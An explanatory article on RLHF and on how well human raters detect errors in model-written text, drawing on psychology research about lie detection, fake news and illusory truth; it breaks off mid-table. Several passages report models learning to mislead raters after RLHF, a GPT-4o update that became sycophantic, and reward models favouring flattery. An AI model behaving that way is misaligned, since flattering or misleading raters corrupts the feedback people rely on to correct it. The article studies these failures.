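# How well people detect errors in what language models write, and what this means for training on human preferences

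## What does a human rating measure, and how does it train a model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. After its first round of training, on a vast body of existing writing, it continues a passage better than it answers a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model at this stage given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about a governor, a senator, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in later stages of training, one of which depends on people's opinions of its answers. These people are raters, whether a company pays them or they are ordinary users leaving feedback.

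Raters often judge an answer without checking it. Language models sometimes present false or invented statements as fact, which is usually called hallucination, and a fluently written false statement looks much like a true one. How many errors raters notice therefore matters to anyone who acts on an answer. It also matters for training, which makes the answers that raters like more common.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human ratings to train a model. It began with problems where nobody could write down a formula for a good result. According to Lambert, the intuition behind it is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good answer themselves. This is plausible for tone, clarity and usefulness, but less obvious for truth, since checking a claim about an unfamiliar subject can take as much work as researching it from scratch.

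### How ratings become a reward

The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations, or good answers to prompts, and they trained GPT-3 to imitate these, using about 13,000 prompts. The team then sampled several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking therefore contains between six and 36 pairs of answers.

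These pairs trained a reward model, a language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. In the last stage, which needed no labels from raters, the assistant answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can then collect new comparisons on the improved assistant and repeat the process.

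To get from rankings to numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the reward $r_A$ and answer B the reward $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose A with probability of about 0.73. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts.

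Training uses the same formula to infer scores from raters' choices. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, and training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. If many raters see this pair and 73% choose A and 27% choose B, a score difference of about 1 fits their choices best.

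This calculation has no term for truth. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative shown. A rater can prefer an answer with one invented date to an answer with two, and the reward model then learns to score the first one higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as a binary logit, economists' standard model of a choice between two options. On that reading, the fitted rewards approximate the raters' preferences, while the true reward remains unobserved.

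Ouyang and colleagues did put one brake on the last stage. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the quantity that the assistant had to maximise was (leaving aside a further term that preserved its earlier skills)

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the answer under the assistant in training, $\pi_0$ is its probability before reinforcement learning began, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times as likely loses about 0.23 from its reward. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. But it depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, so a correct answer and a convincing false one receive the same penalty for the same shift.

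Training has changed since 2022. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic check. Some methods train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Other language models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though the proportions of human and machine comparisons used for the latest models are not public.

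### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

The procedure involves three quantities that are easy to confuse: whether the answer is correct, whether a rater approves it, and the score that the reward model gives it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, write them as $R^*$, $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^{\text{train}}$. In an experiment, researchers use a gold label in place of correctness. This is the best available verdict, from tests, documents or experts without a time limit. Like a rating, it is an approximation, but it takes far more effort to produce.

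Their programming task shows how a program's correctness, the raters' judgment of it and its training reward can differ. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. The raters, ten computing and electronics students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple, with no large numbers or long strings. The researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they imitated these habits by giving a program the training reward if it passed the two simplest official tests. A program that fails only on large inputs can therefore receive the full reward, and probably the rater's approval, despite being wrong.

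Wen and colleagues then found that the rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, nearly as well as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49, so whether a program passed two easy tests predicted a rater's verdict better than whether it worked.

The reliability figures that developers publish measure agreement with raters, not whether the raters are right. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with 69.6%. These rates are respectable for a task that leaves so much room for taste, but two raters can agree on which response is better because both overlooked the same false date.

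A rating also depends on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluation. A contractor who preferred a useful answer with a small error to a correct but useless one during training data collection may have noticed the error and followed the instructions, or may have missed it. The preference rating is the same in both cases, so a study of error detection has to ask raters about correctness directly.

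### Who rates, and what a rater can check

Developers can set the conditions under which paid annotators work. Ouyang and colleagues selected theirs partly for agreement with the researchers' rankings and partly for skill with sensitive content, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. None of the selection criteria directly tested fact-checking. Because other people had written most of the prompts, the annotators also had to guess what those people wanted.

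Users know what they wanted, but someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, and a user who gives a thumbs-up is judging one answer without an alternative to compare it with. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists other signals developers might collect, such as whether the user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. It chooses heart reactions, partly because they correlate with long-term satisfaction. Satisfaction is reasonable to measure for a product, but a false answer can satisfy a user as long as they don't notice the error.

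The timing of a thumbs-up also distorts what it measures. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of successive versions of a chat model in commercial use, reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and reacted only to the final, concrete answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks or good night, which rewarded flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by recognising the kind of request and ignoring the quality of the reply. The developers used these signals as an extra score for ranking candidate answers but did not optimise the model against them directly.

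OpenAI used such a signal more directly in April 2025, when an update to its model GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to its May 2025 post *Expanding on sycophancy*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025), so the episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings.

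Some kinds of error are harder for any rater to catch than others. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in answers from several models. An attentive reader can find one type, contradiction within an answer, from the text alone, and the same is true of an argument whose conclusion does not follow. A rater can find what the paper calls inconsistency, where the answer misstates something in the request, by comparing the two. To catch a factual error, the rater must already know the fact or look it up. Agreement between crowdworkers, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals to answer and 0.64 for factual errors.

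Raters do not fully separate these types of error. As an attention test, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Switching the prompt makes an answer off topic but adds no factual errors or self-contradictions, yet crowdworkers marked these answers down for both. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their specific judgments. If so, even a box labelled "factual error" partly records whether the rater liked the answer.

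Raters also don't always check for errors that the text would let them find. In Wen and colleagues' other task, raters could see the whole source passage and had to decide which of two answers to a question about it was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the raters had three minutes, which is too little time for most people to read one through. The gold labels (the answers treated as correct) came from three to five people with no time limit.

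### Measuring how well a rater detects errors

A researcher with gold labels can count how many answers a rater judged correctly. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater marks as wrong. The false positive rate is the remaining share, which the rater accepts. "Positive" here means a verdict of "correct".

Neither figure is enough alone, since a rater who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. Discernment also takes right answers into account. It is how much more a person believes true statements than false ones, and with yes-or-no verdicts it equals the approval rate for right answers minus the approval rate for wrong ones. Truth bias is a tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are.

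Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong. A rater rejects 12 of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 8 of the 80 right ones. The detection rate is 60%, and the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, is 40%. Of the 80 answers the rater approves, 8 are wrong. In a second case, the wrong answers are more convincing and the rater catches only 7 of them, while everything else stays the same. The table compares these two cases with a rater who approves every answer without reading it.

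| | Wrong answers as at first | Wrong answers more convincing | Rater who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved, of 80 | 72 | 72 | 80 |
| Wrong answers approved, of 20 | 8 | 13 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 35% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Discernment (percentage points) | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Verdicts that match the gold label | 84% | 79% | 80% |

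The bottom row shows why overall accuracy can mislead. When most answers are right, a rater who approves everything scores well, and the careful rater in the first column scores only four points higher. In the second column, the careful rater scores slightly lower than someone who approves every answer without reading any, even though only the careful rater has any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

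Truth bias is also hard to see in this set. The rater in the first column approves 80 answers in a set where 80 are right, which looks like perfect balance. If half the answers were wrong, the same rater, still approving 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, would approve 65% of the set. Another rater who approved 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would also have a discernment of 50 points, but would lean towards doubt. This is why experiments on the judgement of truth need a known mix of true and false items, and their accuracy figures do not apply to a different mix.

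Two models are hard to compare because they may fail on different questions, and some errors are harder to see than others. Wen and colleagues therefore computed the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

The approval rate is the most important row for training because a developer can observe it without gold labels. It rises from 80% to 85% while correctness stays at 80%, the pattern that Wen and colleagues later reported in models after RLHF. If the reward is based on approvals, each of the 13 wrong answers that the rater accepted receives the same reward as each of the 72 right ones.

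## How well do people judge truth without looking anything up?

The detection rates in the table above are invented. Psychologists have measured real ones for decades, mostly with statements made by people. In their best-known result, which comes from research on lying, people trying to tell lies from truths are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People do noticeably better with news headlines and encyclopedia articles, so the 54% figure doesn't measure how well they judge truth in general.

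### Judging whether a speaker is lying

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages, each from a different speaker. A typical message lasted 52 seconds, and most studies used video with sound. The judges had no special training, no polygraph and nothing to look up. They accepted 61% of the truthful messages and 52.5% of the lies (their false positive rate), so their discernment was only about 9 percentage points.

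Average accuracy varies little between studies. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%, but much of that spread comes from small samples, and Bond and DePaulo estimate that the true averages have a standard deviation of only 4.5 points. Individuals also differ little. In a later analysis by the same researchers, described in Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual scored about 75%, no higher than the luckiest guesser would have. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

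Some of the studies asked for a rating of truthfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict. To combine both kinds of study, Bond and DePaulo used Cohen's *d*, which here is the average judgement of truths minus the average judgement of lies, divided by a standard deviation. They found a *d* of about 0.40, which is medium-sized by the standards of social psychology. Three earlier reviews of smaller sets of studies had reported values between 0.86 and 1.14, more than twice as large.

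Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, a summary of his own research, attributes the narrow margin over chance to a small number of very bad liars who usually give themselves away. Most other people lie fairly well, and looking honest has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. Bond and DePaulo's comparison of media fits this explanation. Judges who saw only a picture, without sound, were right 50.5% of the time, almost exactly chance. Judges who read a transcript did better, about as well as those who saw and heard the speaker. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, discuss another common explanation, that people have a false stereotype of how liars behave.

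Bond and DePaulo's judges showed a modest truth bias, accepting about 57% of messages when usually only half were truthful. Levine's (2014) truth-default theory offers an explanation. It holds that people presume that what others tell them is basically honest, and abandon this presumption only in certain situations. Levine considers the presumption useful because most communication is honest and presuming so makes conversation efficient, although it also means people sometimes fall for a lie.

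Judging whether someone is honest is different from judging whether a claim is true. Someone who sincerely says that Einstein failed mathematics at school is wrong but isn't lying. A judge who watches a stranger for a minute has only the stranger's manner and story to go on. Levine notes that outside the laboratory people discover most lies afterwards, through a confession or evidence that contradicts what the speaker said. The experiments that produced the 54% figure therefore removed the most useful kind of information. Raters of a model's answer are judging claims, which they can compare with whatever they already know about the subject.

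### Judging news and encyclopedia articles

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles on how people judge the truth of news, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants typically rated about 20 headlines or short items, some true and some that fact-checkers had found to be false. On a scale from 0 to 1, true news averaged 0.60 and false news 0.36, without weighting studies by size. The difference, called discernment, was 0.24. If these averages were the shares of items that people judged true, people would be correct on 62% of an even mix of true and false items.

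In Pfänder and Altay's main analysis, the difference has a *d* of 1.12, nearly three times the value for lie detection, though the two reviews calculated it slightly differently. Of 303 estimates, 298 pointed in the same direction. The average does not depend on a few skilled readers, since 80% of the 42,074 participants whose individual ratings were available rated true news as more accurate than false news.

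People also doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. On the same scale, the average true item fell 0.40 short of full belief, while the average false item was 0.36 above complete disbelief. Pfänder and Altay call this a scepticism bias and estimate its *d* at 0.32. It is the opposite of the truth bias in lie detection. They suggest that low trust in the news and the common practice of presenting items as social media posts may contribute. The bias was indeed stronger for headlines with pictures than for plain text. It was also much stronger for news that favoured the opposing political side, although participants told true from false about equally well whichever side the news favoured.

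These results depend on which false items people saw. Most researchers took false items from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. In three papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, and participants and either fact-checkers or researchers rated them shortly afterwards. Among these papers' 10,170 American participants, discernment was lower and the bias reversed, so that people believed false news more than they doubted true news. Nobody selects a model's errors for being well known or easy to refute, so these three papers probably better reflect a rater's position. Even they may overestimate how well ordinary readers judge truth, because asking people whether an item is accurate can make them pay more attention to accuracy.

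Headlines give a reader little text to examine, but Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, tested people on whole Wikipedia articles. They chose 64 hoax articles about invented people, things or events. All of these articles had lasted a long time and attracted readers. They added 64 genuine articles with similar length, links and layout. Crowdworkers saw one of each side by side and had to say which was the hoax, without searching the web or following links. They were right in 66% of 3,200 comparisons.

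A score of 66% is easier to reach in pairs than on single articles, because the reader knows that exactly one of the two is false. Signal detection theory, the standard model for such tasks, offers a way to convert between them. It assumes that each article leaves an impression of truthfulness that varies at random, and measures ability by $d'$, the distance between the average impressions of genuine and false articles in standard deviations. For a reader with no bias, and an even mix of single articles,

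$$P_{\text{pair}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P_{\text{single}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. A score of 66% on pairs implies a $d'$ of about 0.58, which would give about 61% correct on single articles. For lie detection, Bond and DePaulo found an average $d'$ of 0.24. The hoax readers were thus more than twice as sensitive to falsehood as people judging strangers, but they would still have misjudged nearly four articles in ten.

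Readers tended to suspect the shorter article, although the hoax in these pairs tended to be the longer one. The hardest third of hoaxes to spot were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest third. Readers also wrongly suspected articles with fewer links.

Kumar and colleagues also wrote a program that chose correctly in 86% of the same pairs. It used information that readers could not see, such as the editing history of the article's creator and how often other Wikipedia articles mentioned the subject. With only surface features such as length and links, it scored 47%, as expected, since the researchers had matched the articles on those features. Wikipedia's volunteers can check such outside information when they review new articles. Of the hoaxes eventually discovered, they flagged 90% within an hour of that review.

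Accuracy also varied widely between articles. Readers identified a hoax called "Mama Mo Yeah" 96% of the time, but "TV5 (Malaysia)" only 33% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They recognised a genuine article about DXMM, a Philippine radio station, as genuine in only 31% of comparisons. These errors are systematic, so adding more readers wouldn't correct them. If each reader has a two-thirds chance of choosing wrongly, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong majority verdict. Pfänder and Altay cite evidence that small groups of ordinary people can match professional fact-checkers on news, but this can work only when most of the group is right.

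### Errors that people know enough to catch

People sometimes miss errors even when they know the relevant facts. Many people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", even though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In the original experiments, described in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Across four questions like the one about Moses, participants still answered as if the question were correct 52.3% of the time, even though they knew enough to notice the mistake.

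In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements, put the wrong name at the beginning and asked whether each statement was true or false. Participants missed the error 26.5% of the time. Attention seems to account for much of the difference. Someone trying to recall a number has little reason to examine the name, but a true-or-false question about a statement that opens with "Moses" draws attention to it. A rater comparing two answers for tone and completeness may be more like the person recalling a number.

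The same thing happens with longer texts. *Judging Truth*, Brashier and Marsh's review of research on how people decide what is true, describes an experiment by Marsh and Fazio (2006) in which readers of stories overlooked errors such as a reference to St Petersburg as the capital of Russia. In another study it cites, participants suggested where to bury the survivors of a plane crash. Failing to use relevant knowledge that one has is called knowledge neglect. Because of it, expertise is a weaker safeguard than it seems, since a rater who would answer a direct question correctly can still miss an error about the same fact in a text.

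### Repetition and ease of reading

People tend to believe a statement more when they have encountered it before. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino demonstrated this illusory truth effect in 1977 with statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, participants rated a set of statements, then rated further sets two and four weeks later that mixed old statements with new ones. They judged the repeated statements more valid than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

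Brashier and Marsh cite a meta-analysis of more than 50 studies that puts the effect of repetition at a *d* of 0.39 to 0.49. This is about as large as the difference people perceive between truths and lies, although repetition is not evidence that a statement is true. The effect may be larger in everyday life, since most researchers warn participants that they will see both true and false statements. In one unpublished study that Brashier and Marsh cite, removing this warning doubled the effect.

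Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested the effect more strictly in *The Trajectory of Truth*, a Registered Report. In this format, a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect the data, which makes it harder to publish only the results that worked. They analysed 567 participants and found the effect after each of four delays, from a few minutes to a month. Repeated statements received an average truth rating of 4.52, and new ones 4.14. This difference is reliable but small, and it would change a verdict mainly when a person was already unsure. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of exposures.

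Knowing the facts does not fully protect people from the effect of repetition. Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh (2015) found that repetition raised belief in statements about things people knew as well as things they didn't, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. If people always searched their memory first and relied on familiarity only when they found nothing, repetition would not affect belief in claims they know to be false. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar result outside trivia. Knowledge still matters a great deal, though. Brashier and Marsh report that people are more inclined to believe a false claim about South America's highest mountain than the claim that the Nile is the continent's longest river, because more people know about the Amazon.

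The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people treat ease as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this without repeating statements. People judged statements more likely to be true when they were printed in colours that stood out more clearly from the background. Wording can have a similar effect. Brashier and Marsh cite a study in which people found "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more apt than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks", which means the same but does not rhyme.

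Relying on ease is often sensible. A fact has one true version and many possible false ones, so people usually hear the true version more often than any single false one. They also seem to learn the habit from experience, since participants in experiments by Unkelbach (2007) changed how they used print contrast after feedback that reversed its usual connection with truth. But in an experiment by Koch and Forgas (2012), an easy-to-read font did not make statements seem truer to people who had just watched sad film clips. The pooled effect sizes above come from repetition, and a clear font or a smooth sentence may not shift belief as much.

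### Is "barely better than chance" a fair summary?

Accuracy depends on the mix of true and false items, and in 343 of the 384 groups that Bond and DePaulo analysed, people judged equal numbers of lies and truths. Park and Levine expressed the effect of the mix in a simple formula. If a share $p$ of the messages is truthful, and people judge truths correctly at a rate $a_T$ and lies at a rate $a_L$, then

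$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a_T + (1-p)\,a_L$$

The table applies the formula to Bond and DePaulo's averages for truths (61.3%) and lies (47.5%). It also gives the share of accepted messages that would be truthful and the share of rejected messages that would be lies.

| Truthful messages in the set | Correct verdicts | Accepted messages that are truthful | Rejected messages that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
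| 20% | 50% | 23% | 83% |
| 50% | 54% | 54% | 55% |
| 80% | 59% | 82% | 24% |
| 95% | 61% | 96% | 6% |

When 80% of the messages are truthful, the judges are right 59% of the time. This is higher than 54% but far below the 80% they would get by accepting everything. Their approval is also very weak evidence that a message is truthful, since 82% of the messages they accept are truthful, compared with 80% of all messages. Most of their rejections are mistakes, because about three quarters of the messages they reject are truthful.

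Levine and colleagues tested the formula in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants (*The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages. The table assumes that people judge messages the same way whatever that share is, but they may not if they know what to expect. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, Street and Richardson (2014) told raters that 20%, 50% or 80% of speakers would be truthful, and this affected their early judgements of each statement. A rater told that a model is usually right may therefore start out judging its answers differently from one told to look for mistakes.

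People do barely better than chance when they judge the honesty of strangers from short recordings. They do better with news, especially false stories that fact-checkers have singled out. With the most convincing hoaxes, most readers choose wrongly and would do better by guessing. When a claim contradicts something people know, whether they notice depends heavily on whether anything directs their attention to the error.

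The direction of people's mistakes also varies between studies. Bond and DePaulo's judges leaned towards believing, most of Pfänder and Altay's participants leaned towards doubting, and Brashier and Marsh's own participants leaned slightly towards "true" when they met unfamiliar trivia. A general tendency to believe or disbelieve can't explain all three results. What people expect from a source probably explains some of the difference, so we can't assume either bias in raters reading a chatbot's answers.

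Most of these experiments also told people exactly which statement or article to judge, but someone reading a mostly correct article has to find the false sentence before they can judge it. Kumar and colleagues distinguish hoax articles, whose whole subject is invented, from false facts inserted into articles about real subjects, such as a claim on Wikipedia that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations. They studied only hoax articles, because Wikipedia has no way of tagging a single false fact in a mostly correct article.

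## How many errors do readers catch in text written by a model?

How many errors readers catch depends heavily on the kind of error. In one experiment, people recognised about nine in ten of the false claims a model had written about well-known controversies. In another, the false claims were small made-up details on subjects that most people have never looked into, and people recognised only about a quarter of them. Time, payment and professional training also affect how many errors readers catch, but even under favourable conditions they miss many.

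### Small inventions and large ones

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested how the size of an error affects whether people notice it. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, and left out polarising and obscure subjects. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, wrote three answers to each question: an accurate one, one with a minor invention that a reader would not spot instantly, and one with a major invention. The researchers confirmed the accurate answers against other sources. For example, one question asked what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The accurate answer was white, and the answer with the minor invention was pale violet. The one with the major invention gave neon green and included the claim that the world's space agencies keep the sun's colour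 a closely guarded secret.

The 419 participants, all living in the United States, each saw 18 answers, six of each kind. They could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). A group of 212 participants saw a warning on every answer, modelled on ChatGPT's, that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

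| | Accurate answer | Minor invention | Major invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating without warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Accuracy rating with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Answers liked (both groups) | 71% | 52% | 34% |
| Answers disliked (both groups) | 10% | 28% | 48% |
| Answers shared (both groups) | 15% | 12% | 11% |

People clearly told the three kinds apart, but on average they rated the minor inventions above the midpoint of the scale, which means they leaned towards accepting a false answer. Collecting more ratings would not correct this. People also liked the minor inventions almost twice as often as they disliked them, so a developer who subtracted dislikes from likes would give these answers a positive score.

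Comparing two answers side by side should work better when one of them is accurate, since raters would usually prefer it to a slightly false one. When both are false, raters favour the one whose fabrication is harder to notice.

These readers were also more trusting than people who judge news. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings without a warning were 0.74 for accurate answers, 0.57 for answers with minor inventions and 0.39 for answers with major ones. In Pfänder and Altay's review, people rated true news 0.60 and false news 0.36. The comparison is loose because the items and participants differ, but readers found a chatbot answer with minor inventions about as credible as people found a typical true news item.

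Nahar and colleagues also report that, without the warning, people detected 25% of minor inventions and 48% of major ones, which the paper describes as at or below chance. That description is probably too harsh, because people rated answers on a five-point scale, where guessing would not give 50%. A rating at the midpoint most likely counted as a failure for both accurate and false answers. Across both groups, people recognised 72% of accurate answers as accurate and 29% of minor inventions as false. If these were yes-or-no verdicts, people would have accepted accurate and slightly false answers at almost the same rate (72% and 71%), yet the average ratings of the two kinds differ by 0.78 points. If midpoint ratings did count as failures, about a quarter of the ratings of minor inventions were low, and the rest came from people who believed the answer or weren't sure.

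The warning lowered the ratings of answers with minor inventions by 0.16 points and those with major inventions by 0.26, and left the ratings of accurate answers almost unchanged. This is better than general suspicion, which would have lowered all three, but the effect was small. The warning accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings of answers with minor inventions, and those ratings still averaged above the midpoint. It made people dislike false answers more often but did not significantly change how often they liked or shared them, so a product with only a "like" button would have recorded no clear effect. According to the paper's ethics statement, the researchers told participants that the texts were machine-written and could contain invented content, so the group without the warning label may have had some warning too.

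Afterwards, participants explained how they had recognised false answers. About 71% mentioned claims they could not verify, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. A claim about a secret neon-green sun has all of these signs, but a wrong date or a misattributed discovery may have none.

The researchers got GPT-3.5 to write the errors in this experiment deliberately, at chosen levels of subtlety, by presenting the task as a game. They then used two models to check that each false answer departed from the accurate one. A model's ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than these. The median participant finished the survey in just under 16 minutes, or less than a minute per answer, which left little time to look anything up.

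### False claims on familiar subjects

People did far better in an experiment with an older model, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, collected 220 tweets on eleven subjects, including climate change, the flat Earth, and vaccines and autism. Twitter users wrote half of them and GPT-3 wrote the other half, and each half contained equal numbers of true and false tweets. The 697 participants, most of whom had a university degree, judged whether tweets were true and who had written them.

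| Share that participants judged correctly | True tweets | False tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Twitter users | 72% | 92% |
| Written by GPT-3 | 84% | 89% |

GPT-3's disinformation was more compelling than people's by only three percentage points, although the title and abstract stress this result. The difference was larger for true tweets, which people recognised much more often when GPT-3 had written them. Discernment was therefore about 73 points for GPT-3's tweets and 64 for Twitter users'. People took about 20 seconds to judge a tweet by GPT-3, and between 23 and 29 seconds to judge one by a Twitter user.

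People's sensitivity to falsehood ($d'$) was roughly 2.2 for GPT-3's tweets, compared with 0.58 for hoax articles and 0.24 for lies. Participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of Twitter users, so clumsy writing does not explain the higher sensitivity.

The choice of subjects probably explains it. Most adults have heard that vaccines do not cause autism and that the Earth is round, so they only have to recognise which side a tweet takes. Few people know offhand what colour the sun looks from space. The false claim was also usually the whole point of the tweet, whereas a chatbot's error can be one detail in an answer about something else. Spitale and colleagues also asked their participants directly to look for disinformation, and these participants leaned towards doubt, rejecting 22% of true tweets and accepting only 9% of false ones. After the test, but before seeing their results,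 they felt more confident about recognising disinformation than they had at the start, and on these subjects their confidence was justified.

### Technical answers that readers could check

Programmers judging an answer about code have an advantage over readers of tweets, because they can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied answers by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They first examined 517 answers sentence by sentence and found errors in 52% of them. That result is for a 2023 model and is weak evidence about current ones.

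They then tested whether 12 programmers, 11 of them students, could find such errors. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. For each question, participants judged ChatGPT's answer and one written by a person, in random order and without knowing which was which. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. The participants missed 39% of the wrong answers.

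All 12 participants ran code from at least one answer, and seven looked up unfamiliar terms, so people who only read the answers would probably have missed more. But participants had only 20 minutes and got through about five questions, which leaves roughly two minutes for each answer. The researchers spent about 216 hours on their 517 labels, or 25 minutes per answer. Wen and colleagues' raters had more time than these programmers but far less than the researchers.

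The kind of mistake also mattered. Of the wrong answers the researchers examined, 54% contained conceptual errors, 36% factual errors and 28% faulty code, with some overlap. The conceptual errors usually occurred because ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. For example, one user asked why the file upload area on a web page did not appear. ChatGPT gave advice about file paths and other aspects of uploading files, but the solution was to add an identifier to the page's upload field. Each sentence of such an answer can be true, so a reader who has not fully understood the question may find nothing wrong with it.

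Only 2% of the code errors were mistakes in syntax (the grammar of a programming language), which a computer would report immediately. Another 48% were errors in logic, and 39% involved functions or libraries that ChatGPT had misused or invented. To find these, a programmer has to run the code on a suitable example or read the documentation, and Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors that took this much work to check.

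Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. That is higher than the share of wrong answers in the set (five in eight), but with 12 participants the difference could be chance.

### Wrong answers to puzzles

Readers can detect some errors without outside facts or tools. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents, which anyone can confirm by adding up the prices. Psychologists use such questions in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to question a tempting first answer.

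Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions of this type and an optional chatbot built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each time with a short explanation. Participants opened the chatbot for just over half of the questions. The table shows how often those who opened it gave its answer, and the last column is a form of discernment.

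| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (points) |
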